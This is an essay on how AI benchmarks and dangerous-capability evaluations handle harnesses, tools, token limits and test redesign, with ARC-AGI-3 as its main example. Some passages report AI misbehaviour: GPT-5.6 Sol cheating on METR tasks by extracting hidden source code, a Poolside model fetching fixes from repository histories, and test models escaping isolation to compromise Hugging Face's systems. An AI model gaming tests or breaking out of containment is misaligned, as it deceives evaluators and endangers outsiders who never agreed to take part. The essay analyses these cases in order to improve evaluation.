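In September ARC Prize tested OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, in two ways. What it now calls the Standard harness carries forward only the notes a model chooses to write in its replies. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features each company has built for its own models. For Astra, this meant keeping its private reasoning and compacting long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results for the semi-private games:

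| Reasoning effort | Standard score (%) | Provider Adapter score (%) | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | $26,098 | $17,332 |

With the provider's harness, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning set to "none", 34 points more than its best score with the Standard harness. That setting should leave little or no private reasoning to keep, so most of the improvement from 35.2% to 96.7% probably came from how the harness handled the history. This fits Lencevicius's finding that summaries can close much of the gap.

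Oddly, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with low reasoning in the Standard harness. This may be because a model without private reasoning works through problems in its visible replies, which the harness keeps. But ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* provides for only one run at each setting, so chance may explain part of the difference.

Every run with the provider's harness cost less than every run with the Standard harness. Across 55 games, the run that scored 99.9% cost about $342 per game, and the one that scored 62.7% cost about $475. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

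Dropping old history can raise costs because providers charge less for text they have recently processed. If each request begins with the same history as the previous one, most of its text is discounted. Once the harness starts removing the oldest turns, the beginning changes and much of the discount disappears. In Lencevicius's artificial tasks, the shortened history used fewer tokens than the full one with GPT-6 Luna but cost about three to four times as much.

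At maximum effort with the provider's harness, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many press reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Astra had used the provider's harness and Sol the Standard one. TNW admitted that its own launch coverage had done the same. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, a gain of about 55 points over Sol instead of the 92 suggested by the misleading comparison.

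Sol's 38.3% would not be a fair comparison either, because it comes from the public games. With the Standard harness, Sol had scored 13.3% on those games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones.

### Whether memory is part of the skill

Retained memory contains only what the model has seen and worked out during the game, with no solution and no advice from the harness's designers. The model still has to discover the rules, so retained memory is not a shortcut like the brute-force search on ARC-AGI-1.

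ARC Prize's best argument for the Standard harness is that an intelligent player should be able to decide what is worth remembering. The harness supplies all the information needed to solve each game and lets the model write notes, so if a model finds a rule and doesn't write it down, that is the model's failure. Astra, for example, invented a compact shorthand for recording the positions of objects, the functions of the controls and its plans. One note recorded a plan to extend one mechanism to length 3, shorten another to 2 and then shorten the first to 1.

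The Standard harness also treats all companies' models alike. Memory features differ between companies, and outsiders can't read the reasoning that OpenAI's system passes from one move to the next. If two models are each tested with their own company's harness, a difference in their scores may come from either the models or the memory software.

OpenAI's best argument is that the Standard harness imposes a handicap that affects neither people nor models in ordinary use. The human testers remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning, as they do in ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding software. A person who forgot every unwritten thought after each move would probably play badly too, but that wouldn't show they were poor at learning games.

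Memory is also arguably part of the skill being tested. ARC Prize designed the later levels to require ideas learned in earlier ones, so a player who cannot carry those ideas forward cannot do what the test demands. On this view, a harness that makes remembering harder removes some of that skill, just as taking away code execution does in a test of software repair.

The answer depends on what ARC-AGI-3 is meant to measure. ARC Prize lists four abilities: exploring, building a model of the game, choosing goals, and planning and carrying out moves. All four require some memory, but none requires the player to put everything useful into a short written reply. By this definition, keeping a model's reasoning and summarising its history mainly removes an obstacle unrelated to what the test is meant to measure. Astra's 62.7% score partly measures how well it takes notes, which may be worth knowing,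 but the score is not a good estimate of how well Astra learns unfamiliar games.

The size of the gain can't settle the question, just as a differential boost can't show by itself that extra time in an exam is fair.

ARC Prize could remove much of the obstacle without relying on each company's software by having its own harness make every model summarize the old history in plain text instead of deleting it. All models would still face the same conditions, and outsiders could read what each one kept. Lencevicius's results suggest this could close most of the gap, although he tested only one model on four games.

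Excluding a harness because it is separate from the model may also become harder. ARC Prize predicted in March that companies would build the best general ideas from harnesses into their own systems. Its example was step-by-step reasoning, which began as a way of prompting models and later became part of OpenAI's o1. A company could do the same with memory, and outsiders would then see only a model with a better score.

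### When Astra wrote its own solvers

ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, the newer harness from Duke, which lets a model run code. After every move, PRO-LONG records the action, the model's plan and the resulting board in a log. The log can grow to 320,000 lines, but the model can search it with code and read only the parts it needs.

Astra wrote separate tools for each game. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it started with a program for finding routes, then added others to handle combat, predict where the patrols would go, and check its predictions against the real board. ARC Prize warned that these results reflect the model and its tools together, while the human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

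Unlike retained memory, code can do part of the task itself. Once a model has written an accurate copy of a game, it can try thousands of routes in the copy and then play only the best one. This is brute-force search again, and the scoring rule does not penalise it. In a game where two blocks move through a maze at the same time, GPT-5.5 wrote such a copy without being told to. It then used a standard search method to find routes of more than 50 moves, and scored 100% in all five runs.

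The program did much of the planning, one of the four abilities ARC Prize wants to test, but GPT-5.5 still needed the other three. It had to explore the game and infer its rules, because a search in an inaccurate copy of the game would produce bad routes. Writing the rules as a program may even be good evidence that the model has understood them, since the model can check the program against the log.

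Fox and colleagues tested how much the log and the tools each contributed. These are GPT-5.5's average scores on the public games, with a limit of 500 actions per game:

| What GPT-5.5 could use | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Code and its own notes, but no log | 24.0 |
| Log, with file reading only | 23.1 |
| Log, with file reading and text search | 27.2 |
| Log, with Python as well | 38.3 |
| Log, with all tools, including file editing | 41.2 |

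The full log and the code were much more useful together than either alone, so neither memory nor computation alone explains the whole gain. The model's own notes mattered little once it had the log. When the researchers erased its other files after every call, its score fell only from 41.2% to 40.7%. Without the log, erasing those files lowered its score from 24.0% to 19.9%.

Other harnesses give the model more guidance on how to play. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) have models write each game's rules as a program, test it against what happens in the game and use it to plan their moves. They report a score of 95.35% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games, compared with 13.3% with the official harness. They reran games on which the model scored below 80 with more reasoning effort and kept the better score, which inflates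 the result.

This method includes a good general strategy that people worked out in advance. ARC Prize's original objection therefore applies more strongly to it than to OpenAI's two memory settings, which contain no advice about games. The objection applies less to PRO-LONG, whose prompt is only about 30 lines and does not tell the model to build a copy of the game.

### Two labelled scores

ARC Prize now labels Standard and Provider Adapter results and reports them separately. Standard results compare models under the same minimal conditions, while Provider Adapter results measure how well each model performs with the memory features its company designed for it. Results from other harnesses go on a community leaderboard, where most scores are unverified, though ARC Prize may check an exceptional open-source entry on the semi-private games.

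Results published on 4 December 2026 show why both scores are useful. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with its provider's harness and 70.3% with the Standard one, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. The gap between the two models was therefore 2.5 points with their providers' harnesses and 20.5 points with the Standard one. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best Standard score, 81.2%. The best models have almost no room to improve with their providers' harnesses, but their Standard scores still differ, partly because some models keep better notes than others.

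The *Official Testing Policy* also says that ARC Prize tries to follow the same procedure for people and AI systems, so that neither has extra information or help. Neither harness quite achieves this. People don't lose their unwritten thoughts after each move, as models do in the Standard harness, and they don't receive an automatic summary of a long game. The policy also limits spending to $10,000 per run, but the cheapest of Astra's 12 runs in the two harnesses cost $17,332.

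ARC Prize turns tools off by default, including code execution. If it allows a tool for a particular test, it says so in the published settings. It keeps web search off because a model's searches could leak the semi-private tasks to the web.

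## The general arguments for each response

ARC Prize leaves tools off by default, while OpenAI wants its models tested with the memory they have in ordinary use. Their reasons apply to most benchmarks, but the strength of those reasons depends on how people will use the score. A restriction that helps someone compare this year's models with last year's could be dangerous in a test of whether a model can help a criminal.

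### Why evaluators keep the old conditions

The main argument for restriction is that it lets evaluators keep relying on the existing evidence that a score reflects a skill. That evidence comes from watching people or models answer the questions under particular conditions. A new tool can change how a solver reaches the answers, in which case the old evidence no longer covers the new scores, and nobody has gathered any to replace it.

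The last step is the weakest, because contest writers learned how their problems work from students with pencils, not from language models. A model without Python may still answer from memory, or work through algebra that no student would have time for, as Epoch AI found on the AIME. Withholding Python restores the original rules, but the model is still not the kind of solver the writers had in mind. It does remove one known fault and keep the human scores usable for a rough comparison. That is enough reason to restrict tools on a test like MATH, where people worked under the same rule and the tool is not part of the skill, but not to take search away from a forecaster.

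Restriction also keeps scores comparable over time. If the questions and conditions stay the same, a difference between two models' scores must come from the models or from chance. AISI relied on this to track how fast models were improving at hacking, using the 80% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes 80% of the time. AISI limited every model to 2.5 million tokens per task and estimated in February 2026 that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

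The same token limit can hold back some models more than others. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the trend among the past year's leading models was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. At that rate, a time horizon that doubled every five months under the low limit would double about every three months under the high one. Newer models made better use of the extra tokens, so the low limit understated their lead. Longer tasks also require more tokens, so a limit cuts off the longest ones first.

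A low limit is still valid for answering the narrower question of how much models can do with 2.5 million tokens. Evaluators can also test models at several limits. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) recommends comparing generations of models at equal budgets over a wide range. Restricting models this way gives a fair record of progress, whereas a single low limit can make progress look slower than it is.

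The practical argument for restricting the enhancement is that evaluators can turn off a tool in minutes, while ARC-AGI-2 took more than three years to build. An evaluator who finds a flaw a week before a model's release can't wait for new questions. Limits on tokens or time also make each run cheaper.

Critics reply that evaluators can't always enforce a restriction. Software can count tokens and stop a run at the limit, but a rule in the prompt works only if the model follows it. When a developer tests its own model, outsiders have to rely on its account of the test conditions. And nobody can withhold what a model memorised in training. Evaluators can catch many violations by reading transcripts, but this adds time and expense, so restriction is convenient mainly when they control what is being withheld.

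### Whether restriction isolates the model

Another argument for restriction is that a score achieved with tools depends on both the model and the software around it. A researcher who wants to know which model is better should therefore remove as much of that software as possible.

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, measured how much the harness can affect results. GAIA is a set of tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts online and reading files. Starace ran five models in three harnesses. In the basic one, the model alternated between reasoning and acting. In the second, it wrote a full plan first, and in the third, it took the roles of planner, worker and reviewer.

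On the harder of two sets of questions, the choice of harness changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 28 percentage points. That figure excludes runs affected by a software fault, and counting failed runs as wrong answers reduces it to 14 points. GPT-5.5's accuracy varied by 6 points. The results contradicted Starace's prediction that better models would depend less on the harness.

These results support the claim that a score mixes the model with its software. They also show why a basic harness doesn't isolate the model. The basic loop cost Opus up to 28 points and GPT-5.5 no more than 6, so a comparison using only that loop would have favoured GPT-5.5. (The basic loop also came with a different web tool, which may explain part of the difference.)

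The boundary between model and tool can be arbitrary, because developers can build outside help into a model, as they did with step-by-step reasoning. An evaluator who bans a planning program might still allow a model that does the same planning internally.

An arbitrary boundary can still be useful if it is the same for everyone and the evaluator publishes it. People accept no-calculator exams on this basis. But the evaluator is then comparing models in one harness and should not claim to have measured the models alone. Starace cites a study of 33 harnesses in which the models' scores changed but their ranking stayed stable. A minimal harness may therefore be good enough for ranking models, even if it is a poor measure of how much any of them can do.

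### Why evaluators leave the tools on

Most people who rely on a coding model connect it to a terminal, and many who ask a model about the news let it search. A score predicts how well a model will work for them only if the test resembles that use. The evaluator should therefore leave the tools on and change the questions. CAISI accepts that some tasks require full internet access, and that allowing it can be the most realistic way to find the limit of a model's abilities.

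The strongest objection to changing the test is that the new questions may measure a different skill. When examiners replaced numerical answers with proofs, for example, Grok 4 lost marks partly because it left out its working. People also use models in different ways, so a test that is realistic for a programmer may be unrealistic for someone with a free chatbot.

Measuring a different skill is a problem only if the designers keep making the old claim about the score. They can rename the test and gather new evidence for what it measures. The argument from ordinary use is strongest when the tool is part of the job, as in software repair, browsing and forecasting. It is much weaker for a test of what a model knows or how well it reasons by itself.

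Redesign also removes the reward for exploiting the old flaw. Developers train models to score well, so they may reinforce a shortcut without intending to, as Poolside did when its model learned to fetch fixes from repository histories. If a shortcut gives a model 20 extra points out of 100 and reviewers catch 60% of the cases, the model still gains 8 points. Removing the shortcut reduces the gain to zero without relying on reviewers.

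However, new tests have flaws too. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) studies 26 benchmarks and lists 57 ways a benchmark can mislead people who rely on it. For example, developers can run a test as often as they like. A developer who tries hundreds of versions of a model and keeps the best will gradually fit the model to the test, even without seeing the answers.

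Designers can limit the number of runs and keep the questions private. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that this can make a benchmark less useful for research, because scientists learn more from questions they can download and study. They recommend these protections only for benchmarks used to make real decisions. A flawed public test may still be worth keeping for research alongside a private one used for decisions.

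Redesigning a test is also expensive, and the new test may not stay difficult for long. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had only recently expanded its set of software tasks when it reported that models could already do nearly all of them (METR, 2026), so it had to design longer ones. If a task takes a skilled person a week, measuring how long people take costs a week's pay for each attempt.

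Scores on a new test also can't be compared directly with scores on the old one. Evaluators can partly solve this by running the same models on both versions. If three models score 50, 60 and 70 on the old test and 20, 32 and 44 on the new one, ten points on the old scale correspond to about twelve on the new one. But this conversion may not hold for much better models, and it will be wrong if shortcuts inflated some of the old scores.

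### When a harder test moves the goalposts

If a designer makes a test harder just after a model passes it, people may suspect that the designer would never accept a pass, in which case the test would not be testing anything. ARC Prize has released three versions of its test and plans a fourth, though each change can have a good reason.

A change to a benchmark is a repair if it fixes a specific fault, and a high score alone isn't enough evidence of one. The evidence might be a short script that solves a problem without the intended reasoning, a transcript in which the model opens the answer key, or a grader that passes broken code. To check that the objection is to the method and not the score, the designer can ask whether they would still object if a person had used the method, or if the model had used it and scored badly.

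Solvers who never used the shortcut should also do about as well on the repaired test as on the old one. *LiveBrowseComp* came close to this standard, because people solved about the same share of its questions as of BrowseComp's while the models' scores fell. People found ARC-AGI-2's puzzles harder too, so it was partly a repair and partly just a harder test.

Designers can justify a harder test without finding a fault in the old one. If every leading model scores above 95%, the test can no longer show which model is best. METR wrote longer tasks for this reason, without denying that models could do the old ones. Replacing a test in this way does not move the goalposts, because the earlier result still stands.

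The charge of moving the goalposts is fair when someone takes back what they said a pass would mean. Suppose a critic says that a high score on a contest would show real mathematical ability. A model gets that score without tools or leaked answers, and the critic then says that only original research counts. Original research may well be a better test, but the critic should admit that either the model has the ability or the contest never measured it.

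Designers can protect themselves by publishing, before they see the results, which tools they allow, what score would count as success and what they would conclude from it. The bet on MATH included its no-calculator rule from the start, whereas the Metaculus question left the rule in a comment. ARC Prize set a target score of 85% for its ARC-AGI-2 contest. McGregor and colleagues define a benchmark's reliability as lasting for "a specified amount of time", so designers could also announce when they will retire a test.

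Restricting a tool can also unfairly change the requirements for passing. An evaluator who bans a tool only after a model has passed with it should meet the same standard of evidence as one who writes harder questions.

People can also change an evaluation to make a model look better. A developer might run its model in a better harness and compare the result with a rival's score in a basic one, or look for faults only in the questions its model failed. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified concentrated on problems that o3 did not consistently solve, so it was more likely to find faults that lowered scores than faults that raised them. METR's guide to testing autonomous abilities warns that evaluators can overestimate a model if they wrongly dismiss some of its failures as spurious. Evaluators should check doubtful passes as carefully as doubtful failures.

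### Tests that inform safety decisions

Equal conditions make a comparison between models fair, but to judge how dangerous a model is, evaluators need to estimate the most that someone could get it to do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines the target as the score a model would probably reach if a motivated bad actor worked to improve it, which might involve further training, better prompts or more computation. A low score without tools is a poor guide to that score if bad actors can add the tools themselves.

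Companies have largely accepted this reasoning. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists as one element an intention to run evaluations that do not underestimate a model's full abilities. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tests a model at its highest settings and in the best harness available, using a version that almost never refuses dangerous requests. It treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because someone may later find a better method. One of the framework's descriptions of "critical" hacking ability refers to a "tool-augmented model", so a test without tools could not show that a model does not meet that description.

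OpenAI applied this framework to Astra. On 7 August 2026, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out critical hacking ability. By 1 September OpenAI had gathered more evidence, and its *Path to Astra* concluded that "with the right tools and access" the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

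OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the same caution as a more general practice. The company has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. This gives poor tests another drawback, because a test that is too easy or too full of shortcuts can never rule anything out, and the company would have to add safeguards whether or not the model was dangerous.

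### How much more computation reveals

The best evidence on how far computation raises dangerous-capability scores comes from hacking tests. AISI and the security company Irregular each ran some of their private tests with much higher token limits than usual. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. The average run cost around $10 and the most expensive less than $60, so many criminals could afford to do the same.

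AISI later found that raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the best models' 80% time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. It also tested models on The Last Ones, a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million might have concluded that no model could.

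Extra computation helps more on some tests than on others. McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, ran six models on five tests of other abilities and allowed them far more tokens than evaluators usually do. The gains below are averages across the models.

| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | Limit tried (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
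| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, both tests of software work, are small because evaluators already allow a lot of computation there. Computation still matters on both tests, since going from 1 million tokens to 10 million raised performance by about 25%, according to AISI. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within the usual limit. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it is based on only 12 problems.

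These scores can also overstate what a user would get. Models could submit up to 999 answers in each run, and the researchers counted a question as solved if any answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points when the researchers told the model whether each answer was correct, but only 9.3 points when they did not. A user would get even the smaller gain only if someone could pick the right answer out of several.

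Whether it is realistic to tell the model if its answer is right depends on the danger being tested. A hacker usually finds out at once whether an attack has worked and can tell the model to try again, but someone following laboratory instructions may not learn for weeks that a step was wrong. Evaluators should give this feedback only if the person they are worried about would know the answer was right or wrong.

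### How a shortcut can overstate danger

Leaving the tools on can also produce a false alarm. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and measured its 50% time horizon, the length of task that it completes half of the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its basic harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored such cases:

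| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 | 5–40 |
| Discard | 71 | 13–11,400 |
| Count as successes | Over 270 | Not given |

METR usually counts cheating as failure. That may underestimate a model, because it might have completed some of the tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success would overestimate its ability to do long projects that have no hidden answer. Discarding the cheating attempts removed all the data from several of the most informative long tasks. METR considered none of the three resulting figures reliable, and judged from other benchmark scores and the general trend that Sol was not far ahead of other models.

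METR would have needed better-protected tasks to solve this problem. More computation would not have solved it, and might have given the model more time to look for loopholes. Redesigning the test therefore matters as much for avoiding false alarms as for ranking models.

A method can also be a shortcut in one safety test and a real danger in another. Downloading a published exploit is exactly what criminals would do to attack old systems with known weaknesses, but it is poor evidence if the worry is unknown weaknesses. Some tests also depend on a comparison. OpenAI's "high" threshold for biological weapons concerns how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. A fact that anyone could have found with a search engine in 2021 may raise the model's score, but it adds little danger. The evaluator can measure the added danger by comparing people who have the model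 with people who have only the older tools, which banning search would not do.

False alarms can delay useful products and make people less willing to believe the next warning, and METR (2024) designed its example protocol to avoid being overly conservative. But missing a real danger is usually worse. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that a technique discovered after a model is widely available may reveal that its safeguards were too weak. A developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. When the evidence is unclear, evaluators should therefore keep the tools that a criminal could use and work on removing the test's shortcuts.

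### How much effort is enough

There will always be another way to raise a score, so evaluators have to decide when to stop trying. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls the right amount of effort an open question.

In AISI's hacking tests, each doubling of the token limit raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million, which is about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, the next 5.4 points would require a limit of 100 million tokens, and the 5.4 after that would require 200 million.

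Evaluators could stop adding computation once it no longer lets the model solve new tasks. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" in this way. Irregular suggests looking at the cost per success. If a run costs $10 and one in 20 succeeds, a success costs $200. If a higher limit raises the cost of a run to $20 but one in five succeeds, a success costs $100. At some point the cost per success starts to rise again, because the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong.

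A criminal gang might stop near the cheapest point, but a government determined to break into a system could go well beyond it. McFadyen and colleagues note that scores at high limits show what well-funded people could do, while scores at low limits show how accessible the ability is to everyone else. Safety evaluators should publish scores at several limits, because a single limit would leave out one of these.

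Restricted tests still have a place in safety work. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends testing models both with and without their safeguards, and finds that companies rarely report both. The test with safeguards suggests what ordinary users can get from the product, while the test without them suggests what someone could get by stealing the model or defeating its safeguards. If a company publishes only the score with safeguards, outsiders can't tell whether the model would be harmless without them.

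The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, asks evaluators to bring out a model's abilities properly and to use consistent procedures for all models. These goals conflict when models do best in different harnesses. Running each model in both a common harness and its best one would meet both goals, but would roughly double the cost.

### Fairness and honest reporting

Loopholes penalise developers whose models keep to the intended task, and an unenforced rule can make this worse. It is therefore fairer to redesign the test or use software to enforce the restriction. CAISI advises evaluators who have to rely on written rules to state "all and only" the rules they intend to enforce.

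Evaluators should also be fair to developers whose models used a method that nobody had forbidden. If a test's rules don't mention the web, the evaluator can reasonably discard an answer the model found there, but should not accuse the developer of cheating.

Honest reporting is necessary whichever response the evaluator chooses. AISI asks evaluators to publish their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, so that readers can tell whether a model failed because it was weak or because the test stopped too early. CAISI also asks for the set-up, the method for finding cheating and, where possible, transcripts. Because publishing everything could leak the answers, CAISI suggests releasing transcripts for a representative subset of tasks and sharing solutions only on request.

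Readers should also know who had a say in what the evaluator published. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. METR said the review did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have stopped it from publishing conclusions about risk that relied on private information. Because METR disclosed these terms, readers can consider them when judging the report.

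### Unequal computation and harm to outsiders

Some developers can spend far more on a test than others. In a contest, fairness is a reason to restrict the enhancement, because a common limit prevents the richest entrant from buying a better score. A common limit also helps a customer who wants to know which model is best at a given price.

Costs also affect who can check the results. AISI has a set of 71 hacking tasks and runs each one five times. At $10 a run, that would come to about $3,550 per model, or $35,500 for ten. A government can easily pay this, but many university researchers can't. If safety tests require high limits, a few rich organisations will do most of the testing. AISI is developing ways to predict expensive results from cheaper runs, and has released a tool that stops testing where the estimates are already precise enough.

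For dangerous abilities, however, unequal resources are a reason to raise the limit on enhancement. A low limit may be fair to developers, but the public would learn little from the results about what the richest attackers could do.

Harm to outsiders can justify restricting an enhancement even if the restriction makes the score less informative. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company had reduced its models' safeguards to test their full hacking ability, and that the models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised Hugging Face's systems. Reducing safeguards is standard advice for this kind of test. But the people at Hugging Face had not agreed to take part, and a more accurate score does not justify putting them at risk.

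Evaluators can keep most of the tools and still protect outsiders by building the targets inside a closed network and installing the necessary software and documents in advance. This approach redesigns the test environment and strictly limits outside access. It depends on controls that work, and OpenAI's controls failed. AISI reported in October 2026 that it had tightened security for its own tests of dangerous abilities and had more work to do.

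An evaluator who can't contain a model safely should run a weaker test, treat the score as a lower bound and allow a wide margin for what the test may have missed. Skipping the test would leave outsiders exposed to a released model whose dangers nobody had measured.
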